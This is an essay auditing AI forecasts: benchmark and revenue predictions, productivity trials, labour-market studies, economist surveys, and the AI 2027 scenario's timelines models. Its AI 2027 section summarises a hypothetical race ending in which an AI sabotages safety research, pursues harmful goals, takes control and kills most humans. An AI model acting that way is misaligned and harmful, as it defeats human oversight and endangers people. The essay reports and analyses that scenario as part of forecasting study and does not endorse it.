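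Todd thinks the leaders were only a little too optimistic. He writes that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to eighteen. This roughly fits Amodei's prediction, since AI was writing over 80% of Anthropic's merged code fourteen months later. But Todd worked out the rule after seeing the results, and it doesn't help with a claim as vague as "smarter than any human".

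### A bias, or related surprises?

We should correct for a steady bias among forecasters, but if they have only been surprised a few times by the same developments, a correction could make the next forecast worse.

One sign of bias in forecasts is repeated revision in the same direction, which An and colleagues found in economists' growth forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that successive surveys of AI researchers have consistently shifted toward earlier dates for human-level AI. It also warns that survey results can depend on how questions are worded, who is asked and what numbers respondents are shown.

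But there may have been fewer surprises than the number of missed forecasts suggests. Three developments could account for most of the misses: language models kept improving after 2022, reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and AI became able to do original mathematics in 2026. If each development had been as likely to disappoint as to impress, all three would have impressed one time in eight, which is fairly often. If each had only a 10% chance, as the superforecasters' average in 2022 would suggest, all three would happen one time in a thousand. Both calculations assume the developments were independent, but they weren't fully, because more computing power and money helped with all of them.

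Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, though he reports that some experts see no problem to explain. The panel's results somewhat support his view. By the time its members forecast LiveCodeBench Pro, the institute had already published the results of the 2022 tournament, and the median expert still guessed far too low.

A plausible reason is that skilled forecasters have learned to expect little change. In world politics, most dramatic events that people ask about don't happen, so a low probability is usually right. But the best score so far on an AI test can't go down, and one good model is enough to raise it. People who write forecasting questions about tests also usually pick ones with plenty of room for scores to rise. Employees of AI companies may know about models that outsiders haven't seen.

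Some bias therefore seems likely among people who start from base rates that predate modern AI, but the evidence doesn't support a fixed correction. The 2025 survey forecast 62% on Cybench, and the result was 82%. Multiplying the odds in every forecast by 2.8 would have corrected that error, but it would also have raised the FrontierMath forecast from 40% to 65%, when the result was 41%, and the SWE-bench Verified forecast from 88% to 95%, when the result was 81%.

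Nor can we solve the problem by trusting people who expect AGI soon. In the 2025 survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher forecasts on at least some tests, but they were no more accurate overall than the others. (The others did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.)

### Forecasting the direction and the date

The forecasters in these surveys were much better at predicting which way scores would go than when they would reach a given level. The panel's experts correctly expected FrontierMath scores to rise a great deal, so their median forecast was right that AI would become good at hard mathematics. But anyone who used it to estimate how many years remained to prepare would have been badly wrong.

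When a capability claim rests on a strong trend, it makes sense to start with the trend and ask for reasons to depart from it. We use a scale on which past growth looks steady, such as odds for test scores or doublings for the time horizon. If the trend recently changed speed, we work out what each speed implies. Then we check how much the trend could slow before the claim fails.

One example is the claim that by the end of 2027 an AI model will have an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours on software tasks like METR's. In May 2026 the horizon was 3.1 hours, so it has to double about 1.4 times in just under 20 months, which requires a doubling time of about 14 months or less. The doubling times measured so far, mostly for the horizon at 50% success, range from about four to seven months. If the 80% horizon follows a similar trend, progress could slow to half its long-run pace and the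 claim would still come true. The median expert expects this in 2030, but the claim is much firmer than that date suggests.

Moving the date to the end of 2026 makes the claim fragile. The horizon would then have to double about every five and a half months, which is slower than the recent trend but faster than the longer record. Both claims concern the same technology, but a forecaster could be nearly certain of the one with the later date while giving the one with the earlier date only slightly better than even odds.

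## Comparing the claim with past forecasts of AI adoption and economic effects

A model that can do eight hours of software work affects the economy only if people use it. A *deployment forecast* is a forecast of how widely AI is used, what it earns, or how it changes jobs and output. It depends on AI capability and on several later steps. Customers have to buy the systems, workers have to get more done with them, and employers have to change whom they hire, all on a large enough scale to affect national statistics. Forecasters have made different mistakes at different steps, so their record on one step can be a poor guide to their accuracy on another.

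### Revenue

A company's *annualized revenue* is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Respondents to AI Digest's survey around the start of 2025 forecast most test scores well, but Epoch AI found that they greatly underestimated revenue. So did the seven forecasters who answered Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic were too cautious as well, since they have already passed a projection that The Information described as optimistic. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives the latest combined figure in the table, and Todd reports the superforecasters' forecast and his own.

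| Forecaster | Forecast of annual revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Metaculus, median | $15.7 billion for the same three companies | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $85 billion for the two in 2027 | A rate of $105 billion by August 2026 |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion for the two at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
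| Todd | $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 | Not yet known, but Todd thinks it may be too high |

The totals for 2026 are uncertain. Axios (2026) reported a rate of about $120 billion in July. When customers buy AI through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. But even if a fifth of Anthropic's $65 billion belonged to cloud companies, Anthropic and OpenAI together would still have passed $90 billion by August.

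An outdated starting figure explains part of the miss for 2025. The survey listed the three companies' annual revenue as $4.7 billion, but it was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the outdated figure. The same multiple of the correct figure would have been about $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion. Revenue grew nearly fivefold that year, while many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

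Extending the trend worked better, though it underestimated Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, so Epoch AI noted that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by mid-2026. It called this an aggressive way to forecast, because such fast growth often slows and both companies expected theirs to. Anthropic did overtake OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue stayed close to its trend, but Anthropic's reached $65 billion by the end of July, when tenfold yearly growth would have given about $34 billion.

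You and Bye suggest that AI coding agents became good enough around the end of 2025 to set off a burst of spending. After a similar burst with ChatGPT, OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 but only threefold in 2024, so growth could slow again. They expect revenue to keep rising for a while even if models stop improving, because many potential customers have yet to start using AI. If new customers stopped arriving, better models could still lead existing ones to spend more. A forecast that revenue will be higher in a year could therefore come true in either of two ways, while a forecast that it will triple again requires the recent pace to continue.

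The forecasters who underestimated revenue also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Raising every AI forecast to correct for underestimation would therefore have made this one less accurate.

### How much work people do with AI

The adoption share depends heavily on which meaning of "adoption" a forecaster chooses. These US figures come from surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, except the third, for which Todd gives no source. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports the first figure, Poleg the second, and FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* the last.

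| What is counted | Share | When |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 54.6% | 2025 |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | Nearly 40% | Spring 2026 |
| Work that AI assists | 5.7% | End of 2025 |
| Work hours that AI saves, by workers' own estimates | 2.2% | Early 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected AI to assist 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*. The share was 5.7% at the end of 2025, so the forecast for that year was too low, though by much less than the revenue forecasts. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected only 10.1% in 2030. The share would reach that level by the end of 2030 if it grew by just 12% a year.

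In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that at least a fifth of workers use AI in 80% of occupations and for 40% of job tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half do. Measures of how well AI suits a worker's tasks explain only about half of the variation in who uses it. A forecaster who goes straight from "AI can do 40% of tasks" to "AI will do 40% of tasks" is therefore assuming that people will use AI wherever it can do the work.

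The time workers saved by using AI rose from 1.6% of all work hours in early 2025 to 2.2% a year later. If they had used all the extra time to produce more, it would have added about half a percentage point to growth in output per hour. Economists would have trouble detecting a contribution of that size, because US output per hour normally grows by about 2% a year, with large swings from quarter to quarter. The contribution could also be smaller, because workers may have used the time for something else or misjudged how much they saved.

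### The programmers who thought they were faster

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI that does well on software tests also makes programmers more productive. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

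| | Change in time per task with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

A forecast that AI would make no difference would have been off by 19 percentage points, while the economists' forecast was off by 58. The economists did have some evidence. Earlier experiments had found that AI cut the time for coding tasks by 21% and 56%, but the tasks were artificial, such as writing a very simple web server. Studies at real workplaces had found gains of 14–51%, but they measured output by things like lines of code, which can increase without anyone getting more done. METR's programmers were working on large projects that they already knew very well, so they had less to gain from AI.

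Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show AI is useless elsewhere or that later models won't help. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and newer tools (METR, 2026). Ten programmers from the original study took 18% less time when using AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less time (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more).

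The true gain was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. METR calls the new data "only very weak evidence" of how much AI's effect had grown, but the data still make the 19% slowdown a poor forecast for programmers using today's tools.

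The programmers may have been better at judging where AI would help than how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across all the tasks in the second experiment and 12% on those that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

People's own estimates remain much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. March 2025 falls within the original trial, when programmers believed AI made them faster but it actually made them slower. METR's staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

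Speeding up programmers also doesn't necessarily speed up their company. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but bugs, failures and the time colleagues spent reviewing code had grown several times faster than developers' output. Faros didn't assign AI at random, so something else could have caused part of these increases. But if reviewers are already busy, a company that writes code twice as fast may not release products much sooner.

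### Driverless cars

Programmers can correct AI's mistakes, but a driverless taxi has to handle almost everything itself. In 2016 Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a commercial ride service in 2021. The same year, Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

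All three predictions failed. They depended on the same chain:

1. The cars handle rare and confusing situations without help.
2. Regulators allow them on the road and keep allowing them.
3. A ride costs no more than one with a human driver.
4. Companies expand the service to most of the places where people want to travel.

The first two links held in one place at about the time the companies had promised. In October 2020, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix. A prediction of "a driverless taxi service somewhere in the US by the end of 2020" would have been right. By spring 2025, Waymo was selling over 250,000 rides a week, but in only a few US cities.

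A link in a forecast can also fail after it has held. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. That ended Cruise's expansion plans, but driverless taxis didn't depend on Cruise, since Waymo kept operating.

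Karger and colleagues' *moderate* scenario for AI in 2030 included robotaxis that can drive anywhere people can. On average, economists thought there was a 39% chance that a slower scenario would describe 2030 better.

Like the recession forecasts, these predictions are famous partly because they failed, but they suggest why people could expect driverless cars too early and still underestimate AI revenue. A company can sell an AI assistant that makes mistakes as long as users find its work worth correcting, whereas a system that replaces a driver must almost never make serious mistakes.

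### The 47% estimate

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of computerization. Journalists often reported this as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

Frey and Osborne had asked the narrower question of whether computers could take over an occupation. With other machine-learning researchers, they judged this for 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model to connect those judgments with nine features of the work, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. "High risk" meant that the model gave an occupation more than a 70% chance of being automatable. They suggested this might happen over perhaps a decade or two, but didn't commit to a period. They also said they weren't estimating how many jobs companies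 would automate, which would depend on wages, regulation and public resistance.

This was therefore a capability forecast without a firm date. US payroll employment rose from about 137 million at the end of 2013 to about 157 million ten years later, which contradicts the popular version of the forecast but not the original. Predicting job losses from the 47% requires several assumptions that Frey and Osborne deliberately left out.

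Frey and Osborne's forecast had other weaknesses as a prediction of what computers would be able to do. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn examined individual workers' tasks and put only 9% of US jobs at high risk, because many people in occupations classed as automatable spend part of their time on work that is hard to automate. Frey and Osborne also gave writers only about a 4% chance of being automatable, because they thought computers would struggle with originality.

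### Young workers in the United States, France and Canada

Amodei's forecast was about entry-level office jobs, so if he is right, young workers should be among the first affected. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. It found that, after generative AI spread, employment fell 13% in relative terms among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. In August 2026 the same three economists published *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, which put these workers' employment 19% below that of their peers.

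France has a similar pattern in hiring. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. The American and French results are both consistent with employers hiring fewer beginners while keeping existing staff.

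Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring also fell in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must explain at least part of the decline there. A possible cause in all three countries is the sharp rise in interest rates that began in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

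An older Danish study raises more doubt that AI is responsible. Karger and colleagues report that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers there, but it was unrelated to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing beginners, companies using it should have cut back more than others. However, the Danish evidence is from 2025, and companies might also hire less because they *expect* AI to take over the work.

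A correlation reported by Fortune (2025) has the same problem. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found a correlation of 0.57 between occupations' exposure to AI and their rise in unemployment since 2022. Exposure therefore accounts statistically for about a third of the variation in that rise (0.57² ≈ 0.32). But many of the exposed jobs are in technology, where hiring would probably have slowed even without AI.

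The evidence makes it plausible that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some American and French occupations, but it doesn't establish how much. Even a large reduction would have a small effect on total employment. If 2% of all US workers were under 26 and in the most exposed jobs, and AI reduced their number by 19%, total employment would be about 0.4% lower, assuming none of the people affected found other work.

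### The 2026 survey of economists

Karger and colleagues surveyed people between October 2025 and February 2026, and respondents took eight hours on average. The growth figures are median forecasts of average yearly US growth over five years.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | Growth, 2025–2029 | The same, if progress is rapid | Growth, 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
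| 69 economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 52 AI industry and policy experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| 38 superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| 401 members of the public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The groups hardly differ on the near future. Even if AI progressed rapidly, the median economist expected unemployment of 6% in 2030, far below Amodei's 10–20%. In their written explanations, economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of power and chips.

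To find out what the economists disagreed about, Karger and colleagues combined all their forecasts of growth for 2025–2029 and divided the variance into four parts:

| Source of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% |
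| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from the uncertainty each economist reports in their own forecast. Of the variance that comes from disagreement among economists, about 98% concerns AI's economic effects and 2% concerns AI progress.

AI progress may still matter a lot for growth. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But they expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by about 0.13 points. For someone who thinks rapid progress would bring 20% growth, the same change in probability adds more than two points.

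The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. His claim and the survey's finding could both be right for different groups. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people with the most extreme expectations may imagine AI well beyond the survey's rapid scenario. They also suspect that showing respondents charts of past growth may have kept their forecasts close to past rates.

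### Why published growth estimates differ

Karger and colleagues also review published estimates, including those by Daron Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and Anton Korinek. Some of these estimates are of *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, so the table is only a rough comparison.

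| Estimate | What AI adds to yearly growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | Less than 0.04 in the long run (productivity) |
| Acemoglu (2024) | About 0.07 (total factor productivity) |
| OECD (2025) | 0.4 to 1.3 (output per worker or hour) |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.5 to 1.3 (total factor productivity) |
| Economists in the survey, rapid compared with slow progress | 1.3 (GDP, 2025–2029) |

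Acemoglu's calculation shows where the smaller estimates differ from the larger ones. He assumed that about 20% of the economy's tasks are exposed to AI and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. If AI cuts the cost of these tasks by about 15%, productivity rises by 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07% a year.

The estimate depends crucially on how much work companies will find it profitable to hand over to AI. If they automated 80% of the exposed tasks instead of Acemoglu's 23%, the gain would be about three and a half times as large, all else equal. Aghion and Bunel get a wide range because they vary this share and the speed of adoption. Acemoglu's figure may be too low now that AI is much cheaper and more capable than in 2024, but we can't work out the new share from better test scores.

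Korinek has modeled productivity growth above 18% a year, but in an economy that already has AGI. Very fast growth in such models usually requires AI to automate research as well as production, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Moderate estimates leave out this feedback, and a forecaster who includes it has to argue for it separately.

### No large effect so far

Todd reports that he and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. But this was an easy forecast, since many people who expect AI to transform the economy in the 2030s also expected little change by 2026.

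Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that AI will transform the economy by 2035. The chance of seeing no large effect by the end of 2026 was 90% if it will and 98% if it won't. Seeing no large effect should therefore lower our 30% only to about 28%. Being right about 2026 gives us very little extra reason to trust a forecaster about 2035.

The time that workers save is a better early measure, because it can grow for years before the effect shows up in GDP. If the share of work hours saved by AI keeps rising by half a percentage point a year, it will reach about 4% at the start of 2030. If it keeps growing by a third each year, it will reach about 7%. Either would be a worthwhile gain, but neither looks large enough to cause mass unemployment. Someone who predicts mass unemployment by 2030 therefore needs a reason to expect AI to start replacing work much faster than it has so far.

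## Auditing a long AI scenario: AI 2027

AI might start replacing work much faster if it took over AI research, because each improvement could then bring the next one sooner. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which this happens, running from mid-2025 to about 2030. It includes predictions about test scores, company revenue, Chinese spies and the goals of future AI systems. A scenario this detailed was almost certain to get something wrong, so a single verdict on all of it isn't much use. We need to know which predictions the outcome depends on, which of them we can already check, and how much we can learn from those about the rest.

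### What has to happen in the story

Through 2026, AI gets better at programming and starts to speed up AI research. In early 2027 it can do nearly all the programming at the leading American company, which the story calls OpenBrain, and China steals the company's best model. By the end of that year AI has taken over the research too and become *superintelligent*, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. OpenBrain's staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

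The story then splits. In the "race" ending, the company carries on because China is only a few months behind, and by 2030 AI runs nearly everything and kills almost all humans. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer kind of AI, which turns out to work.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), one of the co-authors explains where the scenario's different parts came from. The table follows the scenario through its race ending.

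| Link | Date in the story | How the authors arrived at it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing | Throughout | Numerical forecast, copied into the story | Mostly on pace |
| AI can do all the programming at a leading company | Early 2027 | Numerical model with many inputs set by judgment | Not yet due |
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | 2026–2027 | Numerical estimates, mostly judgment | Disputed |
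| Faster research leads to superintelligence | End of 2027 | Numerical estimates, mostly judgment | Untested |
| The AI has harmful goals that its developers don't correct | 2027 | One hypothesis chosen from a list | Untested |
| Leaders carry on despite warning signs | 2027 | Narrated | Untested |
| People give AI enough power for it to take control | 2028–2030 | Narrated | Untested |

The numbers behind the first four links played different roles. The team did much of the compute forecast early and copied it into the story. The forecasts of automated programming and superintelligence came later and affected the spacing between milestones, but Lifland says they mainly served to explain the team's reasoning. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the team left it in 2027.

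When *AI 2027* was published, 2027 was already earlier than its authors' medians. It had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but he had since moved to a later date. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander asks whether the team really expects things to move this fast and answers, "Sort of no." Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 was their *modal* year, the single most likely one. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and smaller amounts to each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is a 70% chance that 2027 is too early.

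Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce the most likely story. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something extreme happens. "Nothing extreme" is the best guess for any one month, but the chance of at least one extreme event over two years is 52%. AI 2027 therefore includes some events that its authors considered individually unlikely, and Lifland thinks it perhaps should have included more.

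Counting the unlikely details in AI 2027 is a poor way to score it, because the outcome doesn't depend on all of them. For example, AI 2027 gives the AI one specific set of goals, and Lifland recalls putting the chance of exactly those goals at perhaps 10% or 20%. Many other goals could be just as dangerous. The outcome doesn't depend on the bioweapon that kills people in 2030 either. Lifland considers human extinction "overdetermined" once misaligned AI runs everything, and the weapon is just one way it could happen.

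China's theft of the model is also an inessential detail if a rival American company would put the same pressure on OpenBrain. The link requires only that *some* competitor be close enough to make stopping look dangerous. Crossing out such details still leaves the seven links in the table, and the later ones are the least studied.

### How the first predictions turned out

In February 2026, AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, compared its measurable predictions for 2025 with the results.

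| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025, up from $300 billion | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Task time horizon at 80% success | The curve in a published graph | 66% of the predicted pace |
| The same | The curve from the authors' model | 104% of the predicted pace |

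The group concluded that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, so the estimate depends partly on how we group the predictions.

The revenue forecast deserves credit, since AI Digest's respondents greatly underestimated the leading companies' revenue. The SWE-bench forecast was poor. By the middle of the year, scores had risen only about a fifth as much as predicted, and they still hadn't reached 85% by the end of the year.

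The time horizon has two grades because the graph on the scenario's website didn't match the model it seemed to illustrate. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal noticed the error in 2025. According to the graph's caption, each doubling would be 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. Lifland compared the graph with runs of the model that reached the scenario's date for automated programming, and agreed that the graph didn't represent them. The 104% grade is the right one for judging the model, but the published forecast should get the 66% because readers saw the graph and the group had shared versions of it as their prediction.

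AI 2027 puts the step from automated programming to superintelligence in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Its authors divided this by the pace of 0.65 to get 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly in later years.

As more results came in, the estimated pace rose to about 75% in July. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70–90% in August, depending on which measures they included. Using the pace to adjust dates is reasonable for a link that is already under way, but it can't show whether a later link will happen, because it assumes that the whole scenario will eventually come true.

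### The curve that reached infinity

The dates for automated programming came from a model that forecast when AI would become a *superhuman coder*, able to do any programming task that the best engineer at a leading company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extended METR's time horizon trend. Each forecaster gave a 40–45% chance to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then *n* doublings take:

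4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

The total stays below 45 months no matter how large *n* is, so on this curve AI reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years. As titotal pointed out, this is true regardless of what AI can do today.

One of the forecasters set the threshold for a superhuman coder at a horizon of a month and a half, or about 250 working hours. From a starting point of 15 minutes, that takes ten doublings, or 29 months. From 15 *nanoseconds* it takes 46 doublings, or 45 months. Making today's AI 60 billion times worse delays the result by only 16 months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the delay would be more than 13 years. (These figures leave out the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up research.)

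Titotal also showed that METR's 11 data points barely determine the curve's shape. He fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched the data about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months in that year.

His third objection was that the forecasters had used their judgment to set numbers that looked like results. They gave no range for the 10% or for the starting horizon. Their preferred method was to extrapolate scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, to find when AI would match the best humans. But the code ignored that extrapolation and used dates the forecasters had entered themselves, and one forecaster's dates were mostly earlier than the extrapolation suggested. Lifland replied that the extrapolation had informed the dates and that adjusting a fitted curve by judgment is legitimate. It can be,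 but readers need to know which numbers come from the curve and which from a forecaster's judgment.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but defended the faster-than-exponential curve. They argued that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, which exponential growth never reaches. They also argued that very long tasks mostly need the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two. They now think the 45% chance they gave faster-than-exponential growth was too low.

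These arguments make it plausible that the trend will speed up at some point, but they don't show that it had already started speeding up in 2025, or that 10% was the right amount. Lifland accepts that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary.

Titotal had found another problem by running the model backward. It implied that AI had sped up research by well over half since 2022, though one of the forecasters had put the figure at 3–30%. The authors traced this largely to a bug. After they fixed the errors that titotal and another critic had found, the median date for a superhuman coder with Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The corrected model still supported the claim that a superhuman coder could arrive by then, but it no longer gave much support to the date in the title.

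### Changing one assumption at a time

The group released a new model in December 2025 and has revised it since. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues stopped relying mainly on the time horizon, because nobody knows how long a horizon would indicate that AI had automated programming. They now prefer *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Their target is an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

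The simple version of this model assumes that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table starts from those estimates in mid-August 2026 and changes one at a time. Most of the alternatives come from evidence the authors discuss, and the ten-month case is for comparison.

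| Assumption changed | Date of the automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is 1.2 today, the top of METR's measured range | May 2029 |
| Uplift is 4 today, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | September 2027 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Extra speed doubles every 10 months | Early 2030 |
| Programmers need an uplift of 32, not 20 | September 2028 |

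A large change in the required uplift makes only a few months' difference, so it is hardly worth arguing about. The doubling time matters far more, and the evidence for it comes mainly from surveys in which employees estimated their own productivity. METR's first experiment showed that such estimates can be very wrong. If the bias is constant, the *growth* in the estimates can still be informative, but the bias could also grow as staff become more enthusiastic.

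This model responds sensibly to its starting value, unlike the curve that titotal criticized, but it still assumes steady exponential growth. Lifland moved his own forecast later than the full model's to allow for unknown mistakes.

Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that methods based on the time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. The three methods aren't fully independent, though, because they all feed into the same larger model and he chose the inputs for each. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views.

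### Back to 2027

The effect of AI on research speed had the worst grade of any capability measure for most of 2026. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. AI Futures Project said the grade was low because it had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. METR hadn't yet published its finding that AI slowed experienced programmers down. AI Futures Project's estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of that year.

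Then in November METR published its study of Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's contribution to research speed was five months *ahead* of the scenario. They calculated the speedup from AI as 2^0.8, or about 1.7, where 2 is METR's estimate of the overall acceleration and 0.8 is AI's share of it.

A quantity that goes from far behind to ahead in three months is hard to measure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate from test scores as 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. If that were the right figure for Anthropic and AI's share were still 80%, the speedup from AI would be 1.3 instead of 1.7. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in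 October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, offers another explanation for part of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more compute for experiments. If Anthropic's experiment compute had grown to twice its usual trend, this alone would speed up progress 1.24-fold, by one model's estimate. He also doubts the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. Even a sevenfold speedup would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such trade-offs, their answers implied a speedup of about 1.3-fold.

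The authors' forecast dates became much earlier in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance that a *superhuman AI researcher* would exist before 2029. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Since November, he and his co-authors have all expected such an AI in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

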